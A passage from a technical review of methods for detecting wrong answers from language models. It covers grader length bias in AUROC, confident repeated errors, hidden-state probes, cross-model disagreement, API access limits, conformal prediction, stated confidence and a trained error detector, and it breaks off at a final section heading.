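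Ou and colleagues also ranked all 16 methods they tested without reasoning, using seven measures of ranking, calibration and selective risk. Deg and a related score came first, followed by sequence probability. Sequence probability looks better here than in the Llama rows, but three of the seven measures concern calibration, which matters less for deciding which answers to check.

### How a shared length bias distorts AUROC

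An AUROC depends on the grader as well as the uncertainty score. Thousands of free-text answers are too many to check by hand, so researchers use an automatic grader to mark each one right or wrong. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) worked out how the grader's mistakes affect the AUROC.

They begin with mistakes that are unrelated to the uncertainty score. Let a be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and b the share marked wrong that really are wrong. Now take one answer marked right and one marked wrong:

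1. With probability ab, both marks are correct. The uncertainty score puts the two answers in the expected order with probability A, its true AUROC.
2. With probability (1 − a)(1 − b), both marks are wrong. The expected order is then backwards, and the score produces it with probability 1 − A.
3. Otherwise, both answers are really right or both are really wrong, and the order is a coin toss.

Adding these up and simplifying gives the measured AUROC, Â:

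$$\hat{A} - 0.5 = (a + b - 1)(A - 0.5)$$

If a and b are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and a true 0.70 becomes 0.66. Every method's AUROC moves towards 0.5, but the ranking stays the same.

The formula fails when the grader's mistakes are related to the score. Suppose a model gives 50 short answers and 50 long ones, and 60% of each are right. Length is then unrelated to correctness, so a score that ranks shorter answers higher has a true AUROC of 0.5. Suppose also that the grader marks half of the right long answers as wrong and makes no other mistakes. It marks 45 answers right, of which 30 are short, and 55 wrong, of which 35 are long. The length score now has a measured AUROC of 0.65. A useful score that does not depend on length and has a true AUROC of 0.70 falls to just under 0.65, slightly below the length score. The formula still applies to this second score, with a =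 1 and b = 0.73.

Sequence probability is susceptible to this bias because every extra token lowers the probability, and entropies that weight answers by sequence probability can be susceptible too. Santilli and colleagues point out that rare words in an answer might also cause bias, by lowering both the model's confidence and the answer's overlap with the reference answer.

### Which graders have the bias

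Many graders penalize long answers. ROUGE-L, for example, finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference, in order but not necessarily side by side. Its F1 version combines recall (the share of the reference that the answer covers) with precision (the share of the answer that matches). If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris", recall is 1 but precision is 1/6, so F1 is 0.29. A common rule accepts only answers that score above 0.3, so it would reject this correct answer.

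Santilli and colleagues compared seven graders. ROUGE-L, ROUGE-1 and the F1 score from the SQuAD benchmark measure shared words, while BERTScore and SentenceBERT compare the texts' numerical representations. AlignScore is a small model trained to judge whether texts agree, and the seventh grader is a prompted LLM, Qwen2.5 72B. They used these graders to evaluate eight kinds of uncertainty score on four datasets and four chat models of about 7 billion parameters, which answered in full sentences.

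Human annotators also checked 450 of the answers, with four people judging each one. The LLM judge and AlignScore agreed with them most, followed by the recall version of ROUGE-L. The other graders' results depended heavily on the threshold for counting an answer as right, and the best threshold changed with the dataset and the length of the answers. At a badly chosen threshold, some graders gave nearly every answer the same mark.

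Changing the grader changed the ranking of the uncertainty scores, especially for sequence probability, its length-normalized version and trained classifiers. The clearest sign of bias came from two scores that only counted the tokens or characters in the answer. They were competitive under the graders based on shared words or numerical representations, but came last under the LLM judge and AlignScore. Santilli and colleagues suggest that the same bias may have inflated the ranking of sequence probability in LM-Polygraph, a widely used 2023 benchmark.

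Grading that depends on answer length has different effects on the two papers that favour single probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues graded answers with ROUGE-L F1 at a threshold of 0.3, so length may have inflated both PRO and the single-answer score. They also tried other thresholds, but none removes the dependence on length. Aichberger and colleagues used an LLM judge as well as word overlap. On short answers, G-NLL's average lead over count-only semantic entropy was 0.019 with word overlap and 0.010 with the judge. Grader bias may therefore explain part of the lead, but probably not all of it.

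If the same LLM grades the answers and helps compute the uncertainty score, its grading mistakes can favour that score. Santilli and colleagues recommend checking any LLM judge against human grades before using it on a new task. ROUGE-L recall avoids the length bias, but a model can raise it by listing several answers, one of which is right.

### Remedies for unreliable comparisons

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, measured how much a researcher could improve a method's results just by choosing the grader. Three of the four authors had also developed G-NLL. The paper compared 14 scores on question-answering datasets. It counted how often each score finished in the top three, first with results averaged over several LLM judges and then with the grader that suited that score best.

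| Score | In the top three, average of judges | In the top three, most favourable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, length-normalized | 56% | 67% |
| G-NLL | 38% | 69% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| P(True) | 25% | 38% |
| Semantic entropy, not normalized | 13% | 33% |
| Lowest token probability | 13% | 50% |

G-NLL looks like the best of these methods with the most favourable grader, but length-normalized semantic entropy is well ahead of it with the average of the judges. However, Ielanskyi and colleagues also write that length normalization was harmful in practically all their settings except one type of test. That is hard to reconcile with this table, so it would be unwise to rely much on the normalized version. Answer length still reached the top three in almost a third of cases with the averaged judges, either because longer answers really were wrong more often or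 because some bias remained.

Their main remedy is to grade the answers with several judge models and prompts, calculate the AUROC for each, and average the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of a measured AUROC could reach 0.04, so a single result might be off by about 0.08. Using four judges halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. An average over many models and datasets is steadier than any one result, but a lead of 0.01 or 0.02 on one dataset with one judge is very weak evidence that one method is better than another.

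They also recommend tasks that a program can mark exactly, such as code with unit tests or text that must satisfy stated constraints. These tasks avoid the grader problem, but the score that works best on them may not work best on factual questions.

Two other tests don't require marking answers as right or wrong. One checks whether uncertainty is higher on questions the given passage doesn't answer. The other shuffles words in the passage and checks whether uncertainty rises with the number of displaced words. Both can be scored reliably, but they measure a response to unusual or damaged input. This can differ from detecting errors, as OOD detection does for image classifiers.

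Ielanskyi and colleagues summarize many experiments using Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Each combination of model and dataset counts as a game between two methods, and the method with the higher AUROC wins. A method rated 400 points above another is expected to win about ten games for each one it loses. The ranking changed with the task, and no single method was best overall. Simple scores often competed well with elaborate ones, especially outside question answering. All the methods did poorly on base models.

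### Which method has better support?

The table combines these results with those of Welch and colleagues. "Sampling" means any score that compares several answers, and "one probability" means G-NLL or the sequence probability of a single answer.

| Task and answer length | Models | Grader | Better-supported method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and simple arithmetic, short phrase | 7B to 8B, and 70B base | LLM judge | One probability, by a small margin (Aichberger and colleagues) |
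| Facts and simple arithmetic, short phrase | 7B to 8B, and 70B base | Word overlap | One probability, but length bias may inflate its lead |
| Facts and simple arithmetic, short phrase | 70B chat | Either | Sampling, by a margin small enough to be chance |
| Facts and simple arithmetic, full sentence | Llama 3.1 base, 8B and 70B | LLM judge | One probability |
| Facts and simple arithmetic, full sentence | Chat, 7B to 70B | LLM judge | Sampling, by a small margin; both are weak |
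| Facts, no written reasoning | 1B to 4B | Any | Sampling on Llama 3.2, one probability on Qwen3 4B (Ou and colleagues) |
| Facts or mathematics after written reasoning | 1.7B to 8B | Any | Sampling, by a large margin |
| Facts or mathematics after written reasoning | 70B and above | Any | No good evidence |
| Facts, any length | Well above 70B | Any | No good evidence |
| Several paragraphs | Any | Any | No good evidence |

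## What can detect a wrong answer that the model keeps repeating?

A confident error is a wrong answer that a model gives with high probability and repeats when asked again. Token probabilities and repeated sampling both miss such errors because both depend only on the model's distribution over answers. Suppose a model gives a wrong date with a sequence probability of 0.97. Ten samples will all give that date about 74% of the time, which gives a semantic entropy of zero. A correct date with a probability of 0.97 would get the same scores. Drawing a hundred samples instead of ten only gives a more precise estimate of the same distribution.

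Farquhar told the University of Oxford in 2024 that AI's most dangerous failures are confident and systematic. Detecting them requires information beyond the distribution of the model's answers. Researchers have looked for it in the model's hidden states, in how sensitive an answer is to small changes in the model's weights, and in the answers of other models.

### How common are confident errors?

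Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, measured one kind of confident error, which occurs on questions the model is able to answer. They tested base and chat models with 7 to 27 billion parameters:

1. They kept questions that a model answered correctly every time, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling.
2. They asked these questions again after some distracting text, such as a child's request for help with a school project.
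3. They collected the wrong answers and measured the model's certainty in each, using the first answer token's probability, its lead over the runner-up token, or semantic entropy.
4. They chose the certainty threshold that best separated wrong answers from an equal number of right ones.

Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the threshold. Chat models were more overconfident than base models. About a fifth of errors had a probability above 0.5 in the base Mistral model and above 0.9 in the chat version. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model was at least as certain of its errors as a 9-billion-parameter one.

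The study left out questions where the model had learned a wrong answer, so these figures are not shares of all errors. Every error in the study disappears when the model gets the question without the distracting text, so asking the question in several contexts should expose many of them. But a misconception learned from training text would probably persist when the context changes.

### Reading the model's hidden states

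TruthfulQA is a benchmark of 817 questions about common misconceptions, with prewritten correct and incorrect answers. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models these questions and answers and recorded the hidden state, the model's internal numbers, at the last token. They then trained a probe, a linear classifier, to tell from the hidden state whether the answer was correct. The table shows AUROC on questions that were not used to train the probe.

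| Model | P(True) | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium (355M) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

The probes do not seem to rely on answer length, since a probe that used only length reached 0.54. The signal they detect also affects what the model writes. Qwen2 7B's error rate was 61% when Cho and colleagues pushed its hidden states towards "incorrect" as it wrote its own answers, and 52% when they pushed them the other way.

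The comparison may be unfair to semantic entropy, because its standard form gives the same score to a right and a wrong prewritten answer to the same question. The probes were also not tested on answers that the models wrote themselves, which a deployed detector would have to judge.

The probes also had an advantage only on misconceptions. On three ordinary datasets, Qwen2 7B's P(True) reached 0.93 to 0.95, about the same as a simple detector built on its hidden states (0.91 to 0.97). Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on those datasets, depending on the model. Training on several other datasets together raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five chat models. Using a probe therefore requires labelled examples from a range of tasks, as well as access to the hidden states.

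### Measuring how fragile an answer is

Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single model. They ask how much an answer's probability would vary across other weights that fit the training data about as well. Let g be the gradient of the answer's average token probability, which shows how that probability responds to a small change in each weight. If Σ is the covariance of the plausible weights, then:

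$$\mathrm{Var}(p) \approx g^{\top}\Sigma\, g \approx \sigma^2 \lVert g\rVert^2$$

The second step assumes that all weights are equally uncertain and vary independently, because nobody can estimate Σ reliably for an LLM without its training data. This leaves an unknown constant, σ², which does not affect the ranking of one model's answers. For aleatoric uncertainty, the method averages p(1 − p) over the answer's tokens. The table shows AUROC averaged over four LLMs.

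| Score | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic estimate | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Aleatoric estimate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both combined | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| P(True) | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The combined score performed best on TruthfulQA, but most of its signal came from the aleatoric part, which uses only token probabilities. On TriviaQA, the epistemic part added almost nothing and P(True) did much better. Grünefeld and colleagues say results vary too much between models for anyone to rely on the method for individual answers.

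This method is unlikely to catch confident errors, and the softmax formula may explain why. When a token's logit changes slightly, its probability p changes in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but 0.0099 when p is 0.99. The method squares the gradient, so, other things being equal, the epistemic estimate is about 640 times smaller for the more probable token. A model that is almost certain of a wrong answer will therefore tend to get a low score on both parts.

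### Comparing a model's answers with other models' answers

A second model has a different distribution over answers, so it may not repeat the first model's mistake. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turn this into a score that needs only the text of the answers. The model being checked gives n answers, r₁ to r_n, and each of m comparison models also gives n answers. A function s rates the similarity of two answers, with 1 meaning identical. The method computes two averages:

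$$A = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s(r_k, r_j), \qquad B = \frac{1}{m n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s\bigl(r_k, r^{(i)}_j\bigr)$$

A is the model's agreement with itself, and B is its agreement with the comparison models. The three uncertainty scores are:

$$U_{\text{aleatoric}} = 1 - A, \qquad U_{\text{epistemic}} = A - B, \qquad U_{\text{total}} = 1 - B$$

The epistemic score is high when a model keeps giving an answer that the comparison models do not give. A measures how well the model's answers match each other, and B measures how well they match the comparison models' answers. Suppose A is 0.95 and B is 0.40 on one question, while A is 0.70 and B is 0.65 on another. The aleatoric score (1 − A) is 0.05 for the first question and 0.30 for the second, so resampling alone would flag the second question first. The total score is 0.60 for the first question and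 0.35 for the second, so using it would flag the first question first. The total is the sum of the aleatoric score and the epistemic score (A − B), so A cancels out and the total depends only on B.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested five chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer: Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The ten tasks were seven question-answering datasets, school word problems, German-to-English translation and news summaries. Each score used ten answers per question, all from the model being checked for the aleatoric score and two from each of the five models for the total score. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model graded the answers. The table shows AUROC averaged over the five models.

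| Task | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.582 | 0.654 | 0.733 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 0.659 | 0.774 | 0.800 |
| Translation | 0.742 | 0.704 | 0.867 |
| News summaries | 0.603 | 0.527 | 0.707 |
| Natural Questions | 0.676 | 0.533 | 0.727 |
| TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.600 | 0.817 |
| AmbigQA (partly ambiguous questions) | 0.716 | 0.520 | 0.753 |
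| GSM8K (word problems) | 0.617 | 0.529 | 0.651 |
| QASPER (questions about scientific papers) | 0.610 | 0.531 | 0.642 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.533 | 0.541 | 0.557 |

The total score had the highest average on every task. The epistemic score did poorly on its own because it subtracts B from A, so it can be low when the model's own answers are scattered, even though scattered answers are a warning sign.

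Some of the largest gains are based on little data. Each model was tested on only 100 items per task and got more than 90% of the CoQA and translation items right, so each of those AUROCs depends on fewer than ten errors. The gain on HotpotQA is better supported, with 29 to 42 errors per model.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested confident errors most directly by pooling all the tasks and taking the 5% of answers with the lowest aleatoric scores, which are the answers a model gave most consistently. Among these, wrong answers had significantly higher epistemic scores than right ones. Some earlier methods consult a second model only when the first seems uncertain, so they would skip these cases.

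Sampling more answers from the same model helped less than sampling other models. On TriviaQA, going from five samples to twenty raised the average AUROC of the aleatoric score from 0.74 to 0.77, while the total score reached an AUROC of 0.89 with one answer from each of the five models. The size of the gain from using several models is uncertain, because in the same experiment the total score had an AUROC of 0.87 with two answers per model, well above the 0.82 in the main results.

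Results also depend on how the answers are compared. The main tests compared embeddings (numerical summaries of each answer's meaning), which can be similar for two sentences that differ only in a date. Using an entailment model instead raised the total score's AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.82 to 0.86 and left the aleatoric score almost unchanged.

The method also helped with two larger commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Adding other models' answers raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Resampling alone was barely better than guessing for both, and Claude's improved score was still too low to be of much practical use. Both models are now well behind the leading ones.

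### Comparing programs by what they do

Computer code makes it easier to tell whether two answers agree, because two programs can be run on the same inputs. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, group programs that produce the same outputs and compute semantic entropy over the groups. With L models, they average the models' probabilities for each group before taking the entropy. The result has two parts:

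$$H_{\text{ensemble}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} H_{\ell} + \text{disagreement between models}$$

H_ℓ is the semantic entropy of model ℓ alone, and the disagreement term is the mutual information used for classifier ensembles. If two models each repeat a different wrong program, each model's semantic entropy is zero, but the ensemble's entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Wei and colleagues found that models often repeated the same error. They generated six programs for each of a set of easy contest problems and looked at the problems where at least three of the six were wrong. At least five of the six were wrong in the same way on 31% of these problems for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. The figure fell to 6% when each model wrote three of the six programs, in which case five could match only if both models made the same mistake.

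The next test used twelve programs per problem and set the threshold so that the system accepted 5% of wrong solutions. With Qwen3-8B alone, it accepted 40% of correct solutions. When half the programs came from GLM4-9B, it accepted 72%. For gpt-oss-20B, adding programs from Qwen3-Coder-30B raised acceptance of correct solutions from 41% to 60%. But the second model also contributed candidate solutions, so the one-model and two-model results are based on partly different programs.

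Pairing models from the same family usually helped less than pairing models from different families. Pairing gpt-oss-20B with a Qwen model strengthened the correlation between uncertainty and the share of tests passed from −0.60 to −0.71, but pairing Qwen3-14B with Qwen3-8B strengthened it only from −0.69 to −0.70. Adding gpt-oss-20B to gpt-oss-120B did not help.

### Different models often share errors

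Another model cannot expose a mistake it also makes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

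Models shared more errors when they had the same developer or base architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for developer and architecture. One possible reason is that strong models mostly fail on questions with one especially plausible wrong answer. Choosing a model from another company doesn't guarantee independent errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

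Almost all the models in a large group can give the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions, each with nine wrong options, that all 37 of its models got wrong. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six others, 36 of them did. Comparing the models' answers would have given almost no sign of an error on those seven questions.

Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more errors, which suggests that today's leading models may share even more, but they did not test those models.

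Multiple-choice tests probably overstate how often different models give the same wrong answer in free text, where there are many more ways to be wrong. Mistakes in the answer key also inflate the measured rate, because models that all answer correctly are then counted as sharing an error.

Models seem most likely to share errors on popular misconceptions, since they learn from much of the same text. On TruthfulQA, which tests for such misconceptions, Hamidieh and colleagues' total score improved the AUROC by only 0.02, to 0.557. They attribute this to the variety of acceptable answers to its questions, but shared misconceptions would have the same effect.

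### Disagreement can also flag right answers

When a weaker model disagrees with a stronger one, the weaker model may be the one that is wrong. Suppose the stronger model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and the weaker model gives a different answer on 225 of those 900. On the 100 questions that the stronger model gets wrong, the weaker model gives the same wrong answer on 40 and a different answer on 60. Disagreement flags 285 answers, of which only 60, or 21%, are wrong. That is about twice the overall error rate, but a reviewer would spend most of the time checking correct answers.

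In Hamidieh and colleagues' results, weaker models probably made error detection worse on the word problems. Llama was the most accurate of the five models, and adding the other models' answers lowered the AUROC for detecting its errors from 0.727 to 0.626. Weaker models can still help. On TriviaQA, answers from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters improved error detection even for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

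Disagreement is also hard to interpret when a task has many good answers. For example, two models can write good summaries of the same article that cover different points. Across Hamidieh and colleagues' tasks, the epistemic score worked best where the models tended to get the same questions right (a correlation of 0.72) and worst where they succeeded on different ones. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by using only programming problems with one correct behaviour.

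## Which measures remain when the provider hides the logits?

A company that runs its own model can compute every measure described so far. A customer who uses a model through an API, an interface for sending it requests over the internet, can work only with the data the API returns. The table lists levels of access from least to most, and each level also permits the measures in the rows above it.

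| Access | Measures it adds |
|---|---|
| Text only | Stated confidence, count-only semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT, Deg, disagreement with other models, a separately trained checker |
| Logprobs for the top few tokens | Sequence probability, G-NLL, PRO, weighted semantic entropy, and P(True) or the MSP over lettered options if the letters are among the tokens returned |
| Full logits | Maximum logit, energy, normalized logits, exact token entropy |
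| Hidden states | Probes, distance scores |
| Weights that can be fine-tuned | Gradient norms, LoRA and singular value ensembles, training the model to predict its own errors |

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) orders similar levels by the information they carry. A model computes its token probabilities from its hidden states, and the meanings of its answers follow from those probabilities, so each step can lose information. But more information does not guarantee a better score, because token probabilities also reflect differences in wording that a comparison of meanings ignores.

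Customers of the leading companies often have only the first level of access. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) write in *Pinocchio* that GPT-5, Claude and Gemini expose little of their internal signal and that even logprobs are increasingly unavailable for recent models. Matsnev (2026) writes in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* that most commercial APIs offer neither logprobs nor hidden states. These are general descriptions, and access can differ between models from the same company, so anyone building a detector should check the provider's current documentation for the exact model.

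### What option probabilities allow

With a little more access, a multiple-choice system can use conformal prediction. This returns a set of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compare several versions. The simplest, LAC, needs only the probability p of each option:

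1. Take a few thousand questions with known answers and compute 1 − p for the right option of each.
2. Find the threshold that 90% of these scores do not exceed.
3. For a new question, keep every option whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, LAC keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15, so probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04 would give a set of two options. A system could answer when the set holds one option and send the other questions to a person.

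The guarantee covers only the average over all questions, so the error rate among the single-option sets could be above 10%. It also requires new questions to resemble the ones used to set the threshold. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, LAC's sets contained the right answer 89.0% of the time on questions in their original wording and 86.5% when an LLM had reworded only the new questions.

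The sets can also be too large to help. On MMLU questions with six options, LAC's sets for Qwen3-8B averaged 2.18 options, while those from APS, which adds up probabilities from the most likely option downwards, averaged 5.72. LAC's sets also averaged 5.72 on a dialogue task, but using −ln p instead of 1 − p reduced the average to 3.38. Both formulas rank the options in the same order, so the difference is probably due to rounding. When p is tiny, a computer stores 1 − p as exactly 1, so all the improbable options get the same score.

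Xin and colleagues also measured what hidden states add. Across five datasets with reworded questions, answer sets built from raw probabilities averaged 2.89 options. A small classifier trained on the same probabilities cut this to 2.20, and one trained on hidden states cut it to 1.37. In all three cases, the sets contained the right answer about 90% of the time. Much of the gain came from better predictions, since accuracy rose from 66% with raw probabilities to 70% with the first classifier and 80% with the second.

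### What counting samples cannot show

A user who gets only text can still estimate a probability by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers. The estimate is coarsest near 1. If n samples all agree, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a different answer is:

$$u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a model gives the same answer ten times, the 95% upper bound on its probability of giving a different one is 26%. A hundred identical answers lower the bound to 3%, but getting it below 1% takes 299, and below 0.1% takes 2,995. An ordinary number of samples therefore can't distinguish an answer with probability 0.99 from one with probability 0.999. Ten samples would all match 90% of the time at 0.99 and 99% of the time at 0.999. With logprobs, a single short answer would show the difference.

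These ties limit how well a detector can rank answers. Suppose all ten samples agree on 80% of the questions a model answers correctly and on 60% of those it gets wrong. Counting gives all of these answers the same score, so 48% of the pairs of right and wrong answers are tied. Even if the counts order the other answers as well as possible, the AUROC cannot exceed 0.64.

The effect of hiding the logits depends on how well the hidden probabilities detect errors. GPT-4 Turbo's probabilities for lettered options had an AUROC of 0.855 in Plaut and colleagues' tests, so hiding them would remove a useful signal. On a set of hard questions that Hayes and colleagues gave to Llama 3.1 8B, four scores computed from its token probabilities had AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.52, which is near or below chance, so hiding those probabilities would not have made errors harder to detect.

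### Asking the model how sure it is

Stated confidence, also called verbalized confidence, is the text-only measure that takes the least compute. The user asks the model how likely its answer is to be right, and the model writes a number such as 82%. P(True) instead uses the probability the model assigns to the token "True", which it may never print.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, June 2026) compared 24 text-only methods on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. Each model answered 500 questions each from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA, usually after writing out its reasoning, and GPT-5.1 graded the answers. Methods that needed repeated samples used five.

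In the simplest prompts, the researchers asked the model for an answer and its confidence, given either as a number or as a phrase such as "I am not very sure", which they converted into a number. In other prompts, they had the model compare answers, either by giving two candidates with a confidence for each or by giving a full distribution, in which the probabilities of the candidates and "none of the above" had to add up to 100%.

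Two of the strongest methods combined stated confidence with agreement between answers. SteerConf asks the question under several prompts, some of which push the model to be cautious and some to be confident. It multiplies the mean confidence μ by a penalty for variation and by the share of prompts that gave the most common answer, a:

$$C = \mu \cdot \frac{1}{1+\sigma/\mu}\cdot a$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the stated confidences. If five prompts produce confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, and four of them produce the same answer, the score is 0.56.

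DiNCo instead prompts the model for its confidence in rival answers. Suppose the model gives one date 90% confidence and, when prompted separately, gives another 70%. The dates cannot both be right, so DiNCo divides 0.9 by the total of 1.6, which also gives 0.56. It then averages this score with a measure of agreement among samples.

| Method | AUROC, average of 12 model and dataset pairs |
|---|---|
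| Phrase, one answer | 0.698 |
| Number, one answer | 0.722 |
| Two candidates, one response | 0.746 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.761 |
| Full distribution, one response | 0.771 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.783 |
| Number, averaged over samples | 0.808 |
| DiNCo | 0.817 |
| Full distribution, averaged over samples | 0.825 |
| SteerConf | 0.826 |

Asking the model for a distribution in one response did about as well as semantic entropy with five samples. Combining the two kinds of evidence raised AUROC by about 0.05. The differences among the best few methods are too small to matter, especially as some AUROCs depend on very few errors. For example, GPT-5-mini got about 95% of the CoQA questions right, which leaves around 25 wrong answers.

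Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On GPT-5-mini, the only closed model tested, the full distribution in one response averaged 0.817 and semantic entropy averaged 0.717. On the other three models, semantic entropy matched it or scored slightly higher. Wang and Zhang suggest that GPT-5-mini varies its wording more, which makes it harder to tell whether two of its answers agree.

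Stated confidence is often far too high. Qwen3-4B answered 26% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 64%, which implies an average stated confidence of about 90%. Its stated confidence still distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.73. Asking for a distribution cut the ECE to 20% and raised the AUROC to 0.80.

The fourth dataset was a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Semantic entropy scored 0.692, a single stated number scored 0.758, and two candidates averaged over samples scored 0.848. The best method, which scored 0.858, had the model write an explanation for every option and then compare them. For misconceptions, considering the alternatives seems to help more than repeating the question, at least when the question lists the alternatives.

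An agent's single confidence score can mix two problems, since the next action may be hard to choose or the user's request may be unclear. Matsnev has the agent state a separate score for each, so that it asks the user a question when the request is unclear. In a simulated household where half the requests lacked necessary details, this raised the F1 score for asking at the right times by 73% over a prompt with a single confidence score. Repeated sampling needs only text, so it also works with black-box APIs, although Matsnev's overview of methods lists it as unsuitable for them. Its main drawback is that an agent would have to draw several samples at every step of a task.

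### Training a separate model to spot errors

None of the models that produce these text-only scores were trained to recognize the target's errors. Hayes and colleagues trained a model, Pinocchio, to do this. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that accepts text and images, on 32,419 graded answers from seven LLMs: Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, Kimi 3 and Qwen3.5-397B.

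Pinocchio's prompt contains the question, the answer, and the names of the benchmark and the model that answered, followed by the question of whether the answer is correct. The score is the yes-or-no version of P(True), with Pinocchio as the judge instead of the model that answered. The user needs only the text of the answer from the target model. The score also requires Pinocchio's logits, which are available because its weights are public.

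The test set had 1,953 answers to questions that were not in the training data.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini as an untrained judge | 0.532 |
| Length of the answer | 0.566 |
| Stated confidence | 0.610 |
| Stated confidence and length combined | 0.649 |
| Pinocchio | 0.863 |

Stated confidence did worse here than in the June evaluation. The questions were harder, many included images, and the prompt asked only for a number from 0 to 100, without any comparison of candidates. The per-model results for this comparison cover GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, so they do not show how stated confidence would do on the four newer models. Pinocchio's AUROC on those four was between 0.85 and 0.86.

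Part of Pinocchio's lead comes from mixing 20 benchmarks of very different difficulty. The models were right on 17% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level problems, and on 88% of those in MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images. A score that ignored the answer and used only its benchmark's overall accuracy would have an AUROC of about 0.75 on this test set. Pinocchio's prompt names the benchmark, while the baselines lacked this information. Pinocchio's AUROC fell to 0.813 without the names of the benchmark and the model. Refusals and empty replies, which are easy to recognize, also count as errors.

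A deployed service usually handles one kind of task, so the AUROC within each benchmark is a better guide. It averaged 0.793 across the benchmarks. It was 0.958 on LiveBench, a mix of mathematics, coding and reasoning, but only 0.653 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.557 on the HLE questions with images.

Pinocchio does use the content of the answer. Hayes and colleagues took 397 questions that some models had answered correctly and others had not. Question difficulty cannot separate right from wrong answers to the same question, yet the AUROC within questions was still 0.726. Adding or removing words such as "maybe" in the answers changed the overall AUROC by less than 0.02.

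### Why sampling failed on the hard questions

Hayes and colleagues tested repeated sampling on open models because it is expensive on closed ones. Each model answered every question in a text-only set of hard problems ten times. They tested five sampling methods, including semantic entropy and a conformal method that uses the frequencies of sampled answers in place of the hidden probabilities.

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Granite 4.1 30B | Devstral 2 24B |
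|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.476 | 0.558 | 0.514 |
| Best of the five sampling methods | 0.574 | 0.588 | 0.553 |
| Pinocchio | 0.811 | 0.806 | 0.836 |

Drawing 40 samples from Llama left the AUROC of semantic entropy at 0.477. The same code reached 0.740 on TriviaQA, so a programming error is unlikely. One cause is that a model often repeats the same wrong line of reasoning. Another is that the entailment model, DeBERTa, was trained on pairs of short sentences. It handles several paragraphs of reasoning badly and can put two answers with the same result in different groups. Comparing only the final results might therefore recover some of the signal, as the better scores in the June evaluation suggest.

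Pinocchio's lead also varied by task. For Llama, it beat semantic entropy by 0.55 on LiveBench but by only 0.08 on GPQA and 0.09 on a chemistry benchmark. Results on three of the seven benchmarks are almost uninformative because Llama got only two to six of 100 questions right on each.

### New models, new tasks and the need for labelled errors

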